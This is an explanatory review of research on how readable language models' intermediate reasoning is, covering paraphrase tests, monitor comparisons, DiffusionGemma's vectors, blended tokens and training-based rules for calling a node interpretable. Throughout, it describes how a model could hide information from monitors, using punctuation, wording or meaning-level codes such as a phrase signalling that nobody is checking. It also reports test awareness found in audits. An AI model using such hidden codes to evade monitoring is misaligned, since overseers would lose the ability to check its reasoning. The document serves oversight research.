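If a reader correctly answers 100 questions chosen at random from a pool, we can be about 95% confident that the reader's failure rate is below 3%, since $0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$. This bound applies only to questions from the same pool. In these tests, the pool contains questions that someone thought to ask and for which they could build a situation with a known answer. An overseer's most important questions, such as whether a model is pursuing a goal of its own, are mostly outside it.

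Results on one kind of question do not reliably carry over to another, even within the pool. Beam and GLM-5.3-Flash both scored low on the tests that the *Beam Model Technical Report* groups under conformity, which presumably measure whether the model went along with someone else's opinion. In one of Fu and colleagues' experiments, training raised a model's score on deception by more than 35 points, but with one monitor the average over all 12 tasks rose by only 2, so scores on the other tasks must have fallen on average.

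Lewis-Lim and colleagues also found that their two measures gave different results. In 11 of 15 settings, training for brevity made the chain of thought less useful for predicting answers to related questions, but monitors could usually still use it to detect outside influences. A tester who checked only for outside influences would have missed this decline, much of which came from the models becoming less consistent.

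Researchers also search for questions that a node should answer but does not. Without such a search, it is best to report a pass together with the questions that produced it. For example, the evidence can support the claim that people can tell from a text whether a hint changed the answer, but claiming that people can understand the text goes well beyond that evidence.

### When a language model does the reading

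Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that people should in principle answer the questions, since the aim is to establish what people can understand. In practice, testers nearly always use language models, which are much faster. Each question needs many runs, often with several judgements per run, and few people would want to read that much text about physics.

The score then depends on which language model reads the texts. Fu and colleagues gave three monitors the same texts and the same record of what the model had done. The table shows the monitors' scores, out of 100, before any special training. These scores were calculated with a version of the formula that leaves out the specificity for runs without an intervention.

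| Model that wrote the text | Qwen3-32B as monitor | Llama 3.3 70B as monitor | GPT-OSS-120B as monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 69.1 | 60.4 | 75.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.4 | 59.5 | 73.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 43.3 | 48.1 | 45.8 |

For Qwen3.5-4B, changing the monitor shifts the monitorability score by more than 15 points. Llama 3.3 70B scores lowest as a monitor on both Qwen models but highest on Mistral, so it isn't simply a worse monitor. A monitorability score therefore depends on both the text and the monitor.

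A person could do better or worse than any of these monitors. Language models read dozens of languages and may recognise abbreviations that most people would not, so they could answer correctly from a text that people would not understand. This risk is greatest when the monitor is closely related to the model that wrote the text, because the two might share unusual meanings for words. People might also notice something odd that a monitor misses. The legibility ratings discussed earlier have the same weakness.

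How much this matters depends on what the score is for. If a company plans to have a language model monitor another model's chain of thought, testing with that monitor measures what the company needs to know. But marking a node as interpretable when measuring opaque serial depth requires evidence about people. One way to get it with little effort would be to have the monitor quote the passage behind each answer and ask people to check, for a random sample of answers, whether the passage supports the answer. If they often can't tell, the monitor is using information in the node that people aren't getting from it.

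## Changing or restricting the contents and watching the model

A reader may be able to answer every question about a node and still be wrong about how the model uses it. For example, a chain of thought could explain a solution in clear English while the model relies on other information in the same text, such as a signal hidden in the punctuation. To check for this, researchers change the node's contents and see how well the model still performs.

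In these experiments, researchers keep the part of the contents that people can read, destroy the rest, and let the model continue. If the model uses only the readable part, it should do about as well as before. If it does much worse, it may have been relying on something people can't see, or the altered contents may have disrupted it because they were unfamiliar. Much of the work goes into telling these explanations apart.

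### Rewording a chain of thought

The usual way to change text is to paraphrase it, which keeps the meaning but changes the wording and layout. *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* (Roger, 2025) gives the example of a model that stores one bit of information by choosing between a bulleted and a numbered list, and uses that bit later in its reasoning. A paraphraser that turned every list into prose would erase the bit.

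In the simplest version of the test, researchers reword the first part of a model's chain of thought and let the model continue from there. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), von Recum, Girrbach and Akata tried this on nine open reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters. They used problems that all the models had already solved: 600 in mathematics, 231 in science and 326 in logic. They cut off each chain of thought at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and had another language model reword everything up to the cut. The original model then continued from the reworded text eight times. They counted a problem as solved if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer.

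Von Recum and colleagues tried seven changes, and the models still solved most of the problems. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy most consistently. The other changes included scrambling a step with random characters, replacing it with a paragraph from Wikipedia and adding a false mathematical claim. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the paraphrase replaced the whole text and the other changes affected only the latest step, though it seems odd that a faithful rewording should do more harm than a false claim.

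Taken at face value, the drop suggests that the models rely partly on wording. There are at least three more innocent explanations.

The paraphraser sometimes changed the reasoning. GPT-5.1 compared 100 reworded texts from each subject with their originals and rated 93 in mathematics, 98 in science and 92 in logic as equivalent. Paraphrasing mistakes in the rest could account for some of the wrong answers.

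The paraphraser also removed expressions of doubt. In the models' ordinary reasoning, about 15% of sentences questioned what came before, as in "Wait, actually, is that correct?" In the reworded texts the share fell to about 7%, and the models continued in the same confident tone. Seven of the nine then wrote 22% to 62% less than before, presumably because they checked less of their work. Adding the word "Wait" after an early paraphrase raised the share of logic problems solved by 3 percentage points on average, but adding it after a late one made almost no difference. A remark such as "let me check" is plain English, so a model that does worse without it is relying on readable content that the paraphrase removed, rather than on a private code.

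Finally, the new style was unfamiliar to the models. A simple classifier trained on their activations could distinguish reworded reasoning from a model's own with up to 99.6% accuracy. Even a trivial change of format can reduce accuracy. In an exploratory experiment with Claude, Roger found that asking the model to divide its reasoning into marked blocks, without rewording it, lowered its accuracy on a mathematics benchmark by 7%.

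### Training on the reworded text

Roger's main experiment avoids the problem of unfamiliar text by training a model on the paraphrases:

1. Collect 10,000 correct chains of thought about mathematics from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
2. Have Claude 3.5 Sonnet reword them in a common, standardised format.
3. Fine-tune the base model of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write reasoning like the reworded texts.
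4. Fine-tune another copy of the base model on the original texts, and compare the two copies on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems.

At test time each copy writes all of its own reasoning without interference. If the original texts had depended on a code in their wording, it should have been harder to train a copy on paraphrases to the same accuracy.

The two copies did almost equally well. Models trained to skip the reasoning, or to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering, did poorly. The reasoning therefore improved performance in a way that extra tokens alone could not.

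In the discussion below the post, Roger uses the small remaining gap to limit how much a code could have contributed. Suppose paraphrasing costs $g$ percentage points of accuracy and destroys a share $q$ of the code. If every part of the code is equally useful, the whole code is worth

$$E = \frac{g}{q}$$

Roger thought it safe to assume that at least 20% of any link between wording and meaning had been broken. The gap was about 1.4 points, so a code would be worth at most 1.4/0.2 = 7 points, while the reasoning as a whole was worth more than 50. A gap of 5 points in a future model would be much more worrying, because the same calculation would allow a code worth up to 25 points. Roger calls this a rough argument. A small amount of visible reasoning might provide most of the benefit, and much of the rest could then be hidden without affecting accuracy much.

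The 20% figure is probably the weakest part of the argument. One commenter pointed out that a consistent paraphraser might translate one code into another. If it turned every numbered list into a bulleted list and every bulleted list into prose, the paraphrases would still encode the bit, and a model trained on them could learn to use it. Roger's paraphraser made some random choices and imposed standard formats, both of which should help to break such links. Rewording the texts in separate chunks made the style less consistent, which might break the links more thoroughly. Models trained on those texts did slightly worse, but the comparison is not exact because Roger had not filtered out paraphrases whose length had changed a lot.

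Anthropic repeated the test for Claude Mythos Preview, whose system card appeared in April 2026. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of part of that document, models trained on the original and the reworded texts both solved about 86.5% of the mathematics problems, and a model trained on empty reasoning solved 16.3%. The scores for the original and reworded texts differed by at most about 0.2 points. Under Roger's assumption, a code would account for at most about 1 of the 70 points that the reasoning added, but with a difference this small, chance affects the estimate more than the exact calculation does.

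These results are good evidence that the readable content of the texts is enough to teach a model to reason equally well. They are less direct evidence about the model that wrote the originals. That model might have used its wording in a way that its retrained copy learned to do without. Roger also mentions that a code might have helped the original model discover good ways of reasoning during training, then become unnecessary once another model could imitate that reasoning.

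### Codes that a paraphrase might miss

A negative result is more trustworthy if the test is known to detect a code when one is present. In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) built models with a known code by training a 7-billion-parameter model on reasoning texts in which a fixed codebook replaced numbers and important words. They chose date arithmetic and two kinds of puzzle as tasks because another small model could rarely solve them without written reasoning.

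Their test doesn't require the model to write anything new. It measures the probability $p_{\text{orig}}$ that the model assigns to its answer after the original text, and the probability $p_{\text{para}}$ that it assigns to the same answer after a paraphrase. The score is

$$\frac{\log p_{\text{para}} - \log p_{\text{orig}}}{-(\log p_{\text{para}} + \log p_{\text{orig}})}$$

A score of 0 means that rewording made no difference, and a score near −1 means that it made the answer very unlikely. When a model is confident, a slight disturbance can look like heavy reliance on wording. A fall in probability from 99% to 95% scores −0.67, while a fall from 50% to 30% scores only −0.27. This is one reason to compare each model with a healthy one, as Liu and colleagues do.

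Paraphrasing distinguished the models with a code from the healthy ones, but the signal tended to weaken after early training, most visibly on a puzzle about finding the largest connected region in a grid. Liu and colleagues note that it was hard to teach a model the code without making it less accurate, which may have distorted some of the scores. Even so, a developer who ran the test only at the end of training might miss a code that an earlier test would have revealed.

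Codes carried by a text's meaning would survive any faithful paraphrase. If a model wrote "the weather is fine" to mean that nobody was checking its work, a paraphraser might write "conditions are pleasant", and the model could still recover the hidden message. Roger worries more about these codes than about codes in wording, but guesses that current models use both equally little.

A text can also pass a rewording test because the important part of the computation was never in the text. In automated audits of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found signs in 7.6% of the model's turns that it was aware of being tested. In most of these cases, the signs were in its activations, not its writing. Rewording the text can't reveal whether this unwritten awareness affects the model's behaviour.

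### Putting text back into a vector

Paraphrasing a chain of thought is easy because the node contains text. When a node contains a vector, researchers need a way to turn the edited text back into something the model can use. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not apply to designs such as Coconut, where the reasoning happens in vectors.

Most of the translation methods described earlier work in only one direction. An activation oracle, for example, can answer questions about a vector but cannot turn a reworded answer back into a vector. A natural language autoencoder has a reconstructor that can do this, which allowed Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to test reworded descriptions. Their test compared the rebuilt vector with the original, but a vector can be close to the original and still not work as well in the model. Testing whether the model's performance depends on what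 the description leaves out would require putting the rebuilt vector into the model and measuring how well it does on ordinary tasks. A drop would still be ambiguous, because the reconstructor might have failed to convey something the description stated clearly.

DiffusionGemma makes this much easier because its own calculation turns token probabilities into vectors.

### Cutting DiffusionGemma's vectors down to a few tokens

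In round $t$ of its revisions, DiffusionGemma first computes a matrix of scores $\ell^t$, with one row for each position and one column for each token in the vocabulary. It divides these scores by a temperature $\tau_t$ between 0.4 and 0.8, which makes the likeliest tokens stand out more, and converts them into probabilities. It then uses the probabilities to average the token embeddings in the matrix $W_E$:

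$$S^t = \mathrm{softmax}(\ell^t / \tau_t)\, W_E$$

Each row of $S^t$ is the self-conditioning vector for one position. In the next round, a small network transforms these vectors, and the model adds the results to the embeddings of the current tokens.

Engels and colleagues tried two rules for changing the probabilities just before this averaging step. One kept up to a fixed number of the most probable tokens at each position, and the other kept all tokens above a fixed probability. In both cases, they left the kept tokens' probabilities unchanged and spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary.

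For example, suppose the model assigns 70% to "cup", 20% to "mug", 5% to "pot", 2% to "glass" and 3% to everything else together. With a threshold of 3%, only "cup", "mug" and "pot" survive. If $e$ stands for a token's embedding and $\bar e$ for the average embedding of all the discarded tokens, the new vector is

$$0.70\,e_{\text{cup}} + 0.20\,e_{\text{mug}} + 0.05\,e_{\text{pot}} + 0.05\,\bar e$$

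The model no longer has the information that "glass" was more likely than "seven". A rule that kept the top eight tokens would preserve "glass" and four others, however unlikely those four were.

Engels and colleagues applied these cuts at every position in every round, then tested the model on programming, competition mathematics and graduate-level science. Keeping only the top eight tokens, or only tokens above 3%, was enough to match the unmodified model's scores. Stricter cuts tended to lower the scores, so the model seems to make some use of the alternatives to its top token.

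They did not retrain the model for this. Spreading the leftover probability evenly produces vectors unlike those the model normally receives, and that unfamiliarity alone could have lowered its scores, as it can with a paraphrase. The scores did not fall, so there is no drop to explain, and in that respect the result is easier to interpret than the ones for chains of thought.

The new vectors contain more than a list of words, because the surviving tokens keep their exact probabilities. A person would see little difference between 70.1% and 70.2% for "cup", but a model could in principle store information in such differences. Rounding the probabilities to the nearest 10% and repeating the benchmarks would test whether it does. Rounding would also bring the vector closer to what a person reads from it.

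### Which tokens survive

The cut supports calling the vectors interpretable only if the surviving tokens make sense. Eight unrelated words would be no easier to understand than the original vector. Engels and colleagues therefore examined the surviving tokens while DiffusionGemma answered 800 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They let the model run for all 48 rounds and sorted each surviving token into the first category that fitted. The table gives invented examples for the last position of "She poured the tea into her cup".

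| Category | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Final token | Matches the token that ends up at this position | cup |
| Adjacent token | Matches a final token up to 10 positions away | tea |
| Similar to final | Among the 50 tokens with embeddings closest to the final token's | mug |
| Similar to adjacent | Among the 50 closest to a nearby final token | coffee |
| Other | None of the above | seven |

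With the 3% threshold, more than 85% of the surviving tokens fell into one of the first four categories, even in the earliest rounds. So most of what passes between rounds seems to be guesses about the text the model is about to produce.

With the top-eight rule, many tokens ended up under "other", particularly in later rounds. By then the model is often nearly certain of one token, but the rule keeps seven more that have almost no probability. These seven are probably noise, but Engels and colleagues still count them as a concern because the rule passes them to the model and nobody can rule out that they convey something.

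The threshold is the better basis for calling the vectors interpretable because it preserves the scores and leaves mostly recognisable tokens. But the categories are fairly broad. With 21 positions and up to 51 acceptable tokens for each, up to 1,071 tokens could count as explained. A token picked at random from a vocabulary of hundreds of thousands would rarely be among them, but a common word such as "the" often would. Sorting the tokens against the final text of an unrelated answer would show how many matches to expect by chance.

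The scores also come from difficult problems, while the sorted tokens come from everyday conversations, where the model may have little to work out between rounds. A larger share of the tokens might fall under "other" when the model is solving a hard problem. Those tokens could still be readable intermediate results that don't appear in the final text, but someone would have to work out what they meant.

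### What equal scores leave open

Matching scores show that the model rarely needs the discarded information on these benchmarks, but it might still need it for a few problems. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 problems and the model solves about 70% of them. Two runs could easily differ by up to 4 percentage points by chance, so if the model needed the information for only 1% of the problems, this would go unnoticed. Comparing the two versions problem by problem, over many runs, would be more informative. Engels and colleagues list as an open question whether the cut fails on particular problems and what those problems look like.

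The model might also use the discarded information without needing it. If it can solve a problem in two ways, removing one doesn't lower its score. This is especially plausible on long answers, where DiffusionGemma can reason in finished blocks of text instead.

Some uses of the vectors might never occur on a benchmark. An overseer would most like to know whether the vectors ever carry a plan to deceive someone, but a set of programming exercises gives the model no reason to form one. Even if the model completes many exercises with restricted vectors, that provides little evidence about situations where it has a reason to deceive.

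One way to avoid these problems is to deploy the restricted model instead of the original. The discarded information would then never reach the next round, so it wouldn't matter whether the original model had some rare use for it. The benchmarks suggest that the model would lose little ability. Overseers would still have to read and understand the surviving tokens, including the ones under "other", and there would be many of them. If two tokens survived at each position for 16 rounds, a monitor would have to read 8,192 tokens for every 256 the model produced. Under Sheffield and colleagues' rule, even these restricted vectors would count as opaque, because a blend of several words is unlike anything in ordinary text.

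### Decoding and swapping continuous thoughts

The cut probably works in large part because DiffusionGemma's vectors are averages of word embeddings. Coconut's continuous thoughts don't go through this averaging step.

There is some evidence that people can read a model's intermediate steps even when it reasons in vectors. Engels and colleagues cite studies that successfully applied the logit lens to these steps, including *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?* (Cywiński and colleagues, 2025) and *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026). These studies also used *activation patching*, which replaces an activation in one run of a model with the corresponding activation from another run. Patching changed the model's behaviour as the researchers expected.

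Patching can help show whether a model uses a decoded value, as an invented example illustrates. A model has to work out how many pens are left if someone has 3 boxes of 4 pens and gives away 5. Its first continuous thought decodes to "12", and it answers 7. In a second problem, the person has 3 boxes of 6 pens and gives away 2. The first thought decodes to "18", and the model answers 16. We then rerun the first problem, replacing its first thought with the one from the second problem. If that thought carries the number of pens at the start, the model should subtract 5 from 18 and answer 13. Neither problem has 13 as its answer, so the model can't have copied it from the inserted vector. If the model still answers 7, the decoded "12" may be a by-product that it doesn't use, or it may have stored the number somewhere else as well.

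Patching transfers the whole vector, including any part that nobody can read, so it tests whether a thought carries the content that people read in it but not whether it carries anything more. To test that, one could build the replacement from the decoded token alone, for instance by inserting the ordinary embedding of "18". An answer of 13 would show that the readable part was enough. A wrong answer would be harder to interpret, because the model might never have received a plain word embedding at that point in its reasoning.

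The studies of continuous thoughts used small models on simple tasks, and a vector that stands for one number is about the easiest case to interpret. A single thought in a larger model might hold several possible plans or a judgement about the user, which no one token could adequately express. Success with the vectors that pass between steps also doesn't extend to activations in general. Engels and colleagues had trouble applying the logit lens to DiffusionGemma's intermediate layers, even though it worked well on the vectors passing between rounds.

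## Judging a node by how it was trained

The last kind of evidence is what training pushed a node to contain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues weigh it alongside other tests, while Sheffield and colleagues base a fixed rule on it. The two approaches give the same result for many nodes but different results for vectors that blend several words.

### The natural language prior

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token in human text. Suppose a passage reads "The bridge was unsafe, so the council". To predict "closed", the model has to treat "unsafe" roughly as the writer did. If it gave the word a different meaning, its predictions would get worse and training would correct it. When the model later writes "unsafe" in its chain of thought and reads it back, it uses what it learned from human text, so the word should still mean roughly what people mean by it.

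Brown-Cohen and colleagues derive two criteria for judging a node from this natural language prior:

1. Training directly pushed the node's contents to imitate human text or to look good to people. Pre-training and fine-tuning on human examples do the former. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs that people prefer, does the latter.
2. Training gave the node only weak incentives to do anything else, and ideally none. Incentives that work against ordinary language are worse than incentives that have nothing to do with it.

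For example, a reward for correct answers does not depend on wording, while a heavy penalty on length encourages abbreviations that readers may not know. The second criterion has no threshold, so people still have to judge how much other training is too much.

### Six kinds of node, ranked

Brown-Cohen and colleagues rank six examples roughly from most to least interpretable. They base the ranking on reasoning about the training, not on an experiment comparing the examples.

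The chain of thought of a model ranks highest when the model has gone through only pre-training and instruction tuning, which uses human examples or feedback to teach it to follow requests. Both kinds of training favour ordinary language, and nothing else shapes the text.

Next come the intermediate drafts of a text diffusion model. In training, such a model typically receives a passage $x$ in which noise has replaced some of the tokens, and it has to recover the original passage $x_0$ in a single step. If $f$ is one step of the model, training minimises

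$$\mathrm{loss}\big(f(x),\, x_0\big)$$

This compares the output of the step directly with real text. In use, the model applies $f$ many times, but each draft comes from a step that learned to imitate text. The argument would fail if training applied two steps before making the comparison:

$$\mathrm{loss}\big(f(f(x)),\, x_0\big)$$

If the model were trained on two steps together, only the second output would have to resemble text, and the first could be in any code the second step could decode. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore apply their verdict only when the model is trained one step at a time.

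The chain of thought of a reasoning model comes third, because reinforcement learning also pushes it to help the model work out the answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this pressure is still much weaker than the pressure from pre-training, though a large increase could change the conclusion.

*Blended tokens* rank fourth. They are probability-weighted averages of token embeddings, like DiffusionGemma's self-conditioning vectors. *Soft Thinking* (2025) uses such averages in place of a written chain of thought, without new training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count blended tokens as interpretable because they are still made of tokens and the training has not changed, but they worry that people might struggle to use them. If each of 100 successive blends included two tokens with substantial probability, the blends would represent $2^{100}$ possible texts, or about $10^{30}$. They are reassured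 by evidence that only a few of these texts matter in practice.

Continuous chains of thought are fifth because they could be interpretable or not, depending on how the vectors were trained. They would remain interpretable if training had made them into ordinary token embeddings, but probably not if it rewarded them only for helping to solve hard problems.

The last nodes to consider are the activations inside a standard transformer. Training does not push them towards language, so they fail the first criterion. A translator may still be able to describe them, but we have no reason to expect them to be readable by default.

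In the less clear cases, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend testing the node, for instance with the paraphrasing experiments discussed earlier.

### What human text contains besides human meaning

Even training only on human text does not guarantee human meanings. That guarantee would require people to produce the text using only what they themselves understood. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this standard with MONA, a training method in which a trusted evaluator approves an AI's actions without looking at their consequences, so the AI can learn only from what the evaluator could understand.

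Training a node to predict ordinary text does not ensure that people can understand what it computes. Chemists choose the words they use to describe an experiment, but the measurements depend on physical laws. A model that learns to predict thousands of such reports could pick up a regularity that no chemist has noticed, and its use of a word like "unstable" might depend on that regularity. Training on human approval has the same weakness. If people prefer code that runs, their ratings depend partly on what the computer does, whether or not they understand why.

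Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect these effects to be small enough to ignore. That seems reasonable for most of a model's vocabulary, though perhaps less so for a model trained mainly on experimental data.

They also point out that one node can inherit the prior from another. If training pushes a vector to resemble token embeddings, and those embeddings were learned only from human text, the vector has a natural language prior too. So a node does not have to contain words to meet the first criterion.

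### Natural-language-rooted nodes

Sheffield and colleagues wanted a rule that separates written reasoning, as current models do it, from designs that could hide far more reasoning. They did not try to decide how much reinforcement learning is too much. They call a node *natural-language-rooted* if it meets three conditions, and they add a fourth that they think the first three probably imply.

*Natural-language initialization* means that the model learned in pre-training to produce human-understandable media at the node. These media include prose, code, data files, images and audio. They also include the output of other natural-language-rooted nodes, so a developer may train one model on another's chains of thought, even garbled ones. Sheffield and colleagues warn that a model that can do a lot of hidden reasoning might teach its student something the student could not have learned alone,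 such as how to hide messages in its text. They therefore want companies to disclose any training on the output of such models.

*No expansion of the output space* means that virtually all the tokens at the node got their meanings from pre-training. Special markers, such as the one for the end of a text, are allowed because each has a meaning that people can understand. Coconut breaks this condition by passing on vectors instead of tokens. Abstract CoT, a method from 2026, also breaks it, by adding new tokens to the vocabulary and letting the model use them without encouraging any connection to human language. These tokens fail the condition because they have no meaning from pre-training, even though each can carry about as little information as an existing token.

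A full-bandwidth transformer is harder to judge because it passes vectors alongside its written tokens. The tokens may count as rooted, but a long computation can go through the vectors instead.

*No reinterpretation* means that later parts of the model must keep treating the tokens as the kind of data they were in pre-training. This rules out designs like the converter described earlier, which turns activations into readable sentences and back. Sheffield and colleagues also consider a model that does this with a natural language autoencoder before each new step of reasoning. If the passages are long enough to rebuild the activations almost perfectly, the model can do the same hidden reasoning as one that passes vectors directly. The rule excludes these passages because training optimised them to carry activations. Researchers can still inspect a model with an autoencoder without breaking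 the rule, since the model doesn't reason through those descriptions.

Under the same condition, a node's status can depend on how its output is used. Suppose a model samples three ordinary tokens, averages their embeddings and uses the result as its next input. Each token is a word, but the average is unlike anything in the text the model learned from, so the tokens no longer count as rooted.

The condition *no gradients passed back through the node* concerns how training adjusts a model. The standard algorithm, backpropagation, works backwards from the model's error to calculate how a small change in each value would affect that error. These effects are called gradients. When they pass through a node, as in two-step diffusion training, training changes the node's contents in whatever direction helps the later layers. An ordinary chain of thought blocks gradients because the choice of a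 token cannot change slightly. Reinforcement learning can still reward a useful chain of thought, but only after the model has written it, so training mostly searches among texts like those the model learned to produce in pre-training.

The order of training can also matter. If a full-bandwidth transformer learns to imitate text while gradients also flow through its vectors, Sheffield and colleagues would still count its written tokens as rooted, because the simultaneous pressure to imitate text keeps them tied to language. If a developer sends gradients through the vectors only after pre-training, as with Coconut, tokens sampled from those vectors may no longer count as rooted.

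A model that edits its reasoning by inserting and deleting words still meets the conditions, since its input and output are both ordinary text. Pictures in a chain of thought pass if they mean what they appear to show and no gradients flow through them. Test-time training, in which a model updates its own weights while working on an answer, normally fails because the weights can carry unreadable information from one step to the next. The conditions don't apply to ordinary training between conversations, because it isn't part of the model's reasoning.

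### Deciding before training

Normal later training does not change a node's status under this rule. A developer can penalise length heavily, train the chain of thought directly, or reward results until the text is hard to follow, and the tokens will still count as natural-language-rooted. Sheffield and colleagues worry that a legibility requirement would lead developers to train models to write text that only looks clear. They also suspect that researchers will find it easier to keep reasoning legible and honest if it still has to pass through tokens.

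Sheffield and colleagues also left out a paraphrasing requirement, under which a model would have to behave much the same when a second system rewrote its reasoning after every step or every few steps. The second system could go beyond rewording, for example by replacing an unexplained 20-digit number with a random one. A model that passed would have little room to hide information in its wording. But nobody can tell in advance whether a model will pass, and current models may fail a strict version of the test. Sheffield and colleagues recommend measuring how models do on this test without making it part of the definition.

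Because the rule leaves out both requirements, a company can apply it to a plan before paying to train the model. Rejecting a design is easier at that stage, because a company that has already paid to train a powerful model has a strong reason to decide that its nodes are interpretable after all.

Redwood Research's companion proposal would include such a rule in company policy. Each company would publish its views on which designs could allow much more hidden reasoning and how it would identify them. It would also state which test results would show that a flagged design does not make monitoring harder, and how it plans to trade performance against monitorability. A design judged "opaque" would then be presumed so unless evidence showed otherwise.

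However, the rule misses changes that matter, such as a chain of thought turning into a private code. Sheffield and colleagues accept this and recommend using their measure alongside direct tests of monitorability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' criteria can take such a change into account, but then someone has to judge how strong the pressure was and often has to test the finished model.

### Where the verdicts differ

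In the table, "yes" means a node counts as interpretable, and "open" means the researchers give no verdict or say it depends on further details.

| Node | Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Sheffield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | Yes | Yes |
| Chain of thought garbled by reinforcement learning | Open: depends on the strength of the training, and needs testing | Yes |
| Blended tokens, with no new training | Yes | No |
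| Tokens passed between steps of discrete text diffusion | Yes, if training used single steps | Yes, if nothing else passes between steps |
| DiffusionGemma's vectors | Open, but Engels and colleagues argue for yes | No |
| Newly invented tokens | Open | No |
| Continuous chain of thought | Open: depends on the training | No |
| Text trained by reconstruction to carry activations | Open | No |
| Stored activation vectors | No | No |

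The two criteria suggest answers for some of the open cells. Newly invented tokens would probably fail, since nothing in their training connects them to human language. Text trained to carry activations is harder to place. A natural language autoencoder's warm start pushes the text towards ordinary prose, but training then strongly rewards a different goal, reconstructing the activations.

The agreement about discrete text diffusion is also less firm than it looks. Sheffield and colleagues suspect that these models will reason much less legibly than models that write from left to right, because many tokens can change at once. They say a stricter definition that counts the models' intermediate drafts as opaque might be reasonable.

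### The dispute over blended tokens

Both sides rely on the fact that a model using Soft Thinking has never trained on blends. Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer that nothing has pushed the model to give blends a new meaning, while Sheffield and colleagues infer that pre-training never gave them a human meaning, since no text contains a word that is 60% "cup" and 40% "mug". Sheffield and colleagues add that even if a blend happened to match the embedding of an existing token, it would play a different role, because it would stand for a mixture of plausible next words rather than being the next word.

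Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested what a model does with these unfamiliar inputs in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*. They recorded nearly a million reasoning steps while QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, solved competition mathematics problems with Soft Thinking. For the steps they analysed, they compared the model's next prediction after the full blend with its predictions after the most probable token alone and after the second most probable token alone. The blend usually led to almost the same prediction as the most probable token, while the second token often led to a completely different one.

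This could happen simply because most blends consist almost entirely of one token. So Wu and colleagues also built blends with 60% of one token and 40% of another that would lead the text in a different direction. They used the logit lens to follow both continuations through the network. In the first two or three layers, traces of both became stronger. After that, the continuation of the 60% token dominated and the other faded. The second token sometimes affected where the reasoning went, but a person who read only the top tokens would have followed most of what the model was using.

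Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, reached a similar conclusion. They replaced individual blends with their top tokens and compared the model's activations. For QwQ-32B, the average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction, was 0.996. But the blends were already close to single tokens, with an average entropy of 0.18 nats, about that of a blend of 96% one token and 4% another. Wu and colleagues' test with 60–40 blends is therefore better evidence about more evenly mixed blends.

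For models with no new training, the evidence favours Brown-Cohen and colleagues. It also helps explain why *Soft Thinking* could present the top token at each step as a readable account of the model's reasoning.

But developers have little reason to use blends in this way. Across eight benchmarks, QwQ-32B averaged 80.1% with plain Soft Thinking and 82.4% with ordinary sampled tokens. The other two models Wu and colleagues tested also did worse with blends. Adding random noise to the blends improved the results, and Wu and colleagues present this as a basis for reinforcement learning. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to a model that reasons in blends. This changes the model's training, which could now reward it for using the rest of the blend.

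Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also studied what models learn to do with Coconut's vectors, called continuous thoughts, which are not averages of word embeddings. Each problem gave invented facts, such as "Every dax is a wug", and a question that required linking several of them. Four pre-trained models learned to answer after a series of continuous thoughts. When the researchers removed the thoughts, accuracy fell by at most one percentage point. The models had learned a shortcut, computing the answer while processing the question and then copying it through the thoughts.

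Small models trained from scratch on a simpler version of the task behaved differently. A two-layer model got 94.5% right with its thoughts and 13.8% without them. Some of that drop may have occurred because the model had never had to work without thoughts before. But the thoughts also showed signs of representing several possible next steps at once, which Rizvi-Martel and colleagues did not find in the pre-trained models.

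These models were tiny, with a vocabulary of 40 tokens, so the results are little help in estimating how much reinforcement learning it would take to change a large pre-trained model. They do show that a vector can come to hold several alternatives when a model learns to reason that way from the start. The researchers detected the alternatives by examining the vector, so it was still readable, but reading only the top token could miss part of the reasoning.

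Blended tokens should therefore count as interpretable only in models that have not been trained on them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' own second criterion would rank a model lower if it had been rewarded for using them well. Sheffield and colleagues' "no" seems too strict for a model without such training, but it is the safer assumption for a company planning a new design, because a company that adopts blended tokens to improve performance will probably also train its model to use them.

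### The dispute over DiffusionGemma

DiffusionGemma's self-conditioning vectors are also weighted averages of token embeddings, so much of the same argument applies, but DiffusionGemma was trained with them. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes two training stages.

Google DeepMind began with the finished Gemma 4 model, which already had a natural language prior. In the first stage, the developers took blocks of 256 tokens, replaced a random share of them with random tokens, and trained the model to recover the originals:

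$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{256} \log p_\theta\big(x_0^i \mid x_t, z_t, H\big)$$

Here $x_0^i$ is the original token at position $i$, $x_t$ is the noisy block, $z_t$ is the self-conditioning signal and $H$ contains the text before the block. The loss rewards the model for giving a high probability to the original tokens. The vectors are built from these same probabilities, so there is much more reason to assume a natural language prior for them than for ordinary activations.

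However, the model also learned to use the vectors. In the fine-tuning software that Google DeepMind released, half of the training examples include a signal computed in an earlier pass, and the other half have zeros in its place. If gradients flow from the second pass back into the first, training can shape the first pass's predictions to be useful to the second, as in the two-step case. Otherwise, each pass learns only to predict the original text. The loss formula is compatible with either, so we can't tell from it whether the model met Brown-Cohen and colleagues' condition about single steps.

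The second stage of DiffusionGemma's training combined reinforcement learning with training to finish in fewer rounds. It raised the average score on a science and a programming benchmark by 10 points and increased the number of tokens produced per pass from 5 to nearly 20. Both kinds of training gave the model incentives other than imitating text, so DiffusionGemma does not quite fit the description that put text diffusion second in the ranking, and is closer to a reasoning model. But this stage also made the model's predictions more certain. A more certain prediction produces a vector closer to the embedding of a single token, which should make the vector easier to read.

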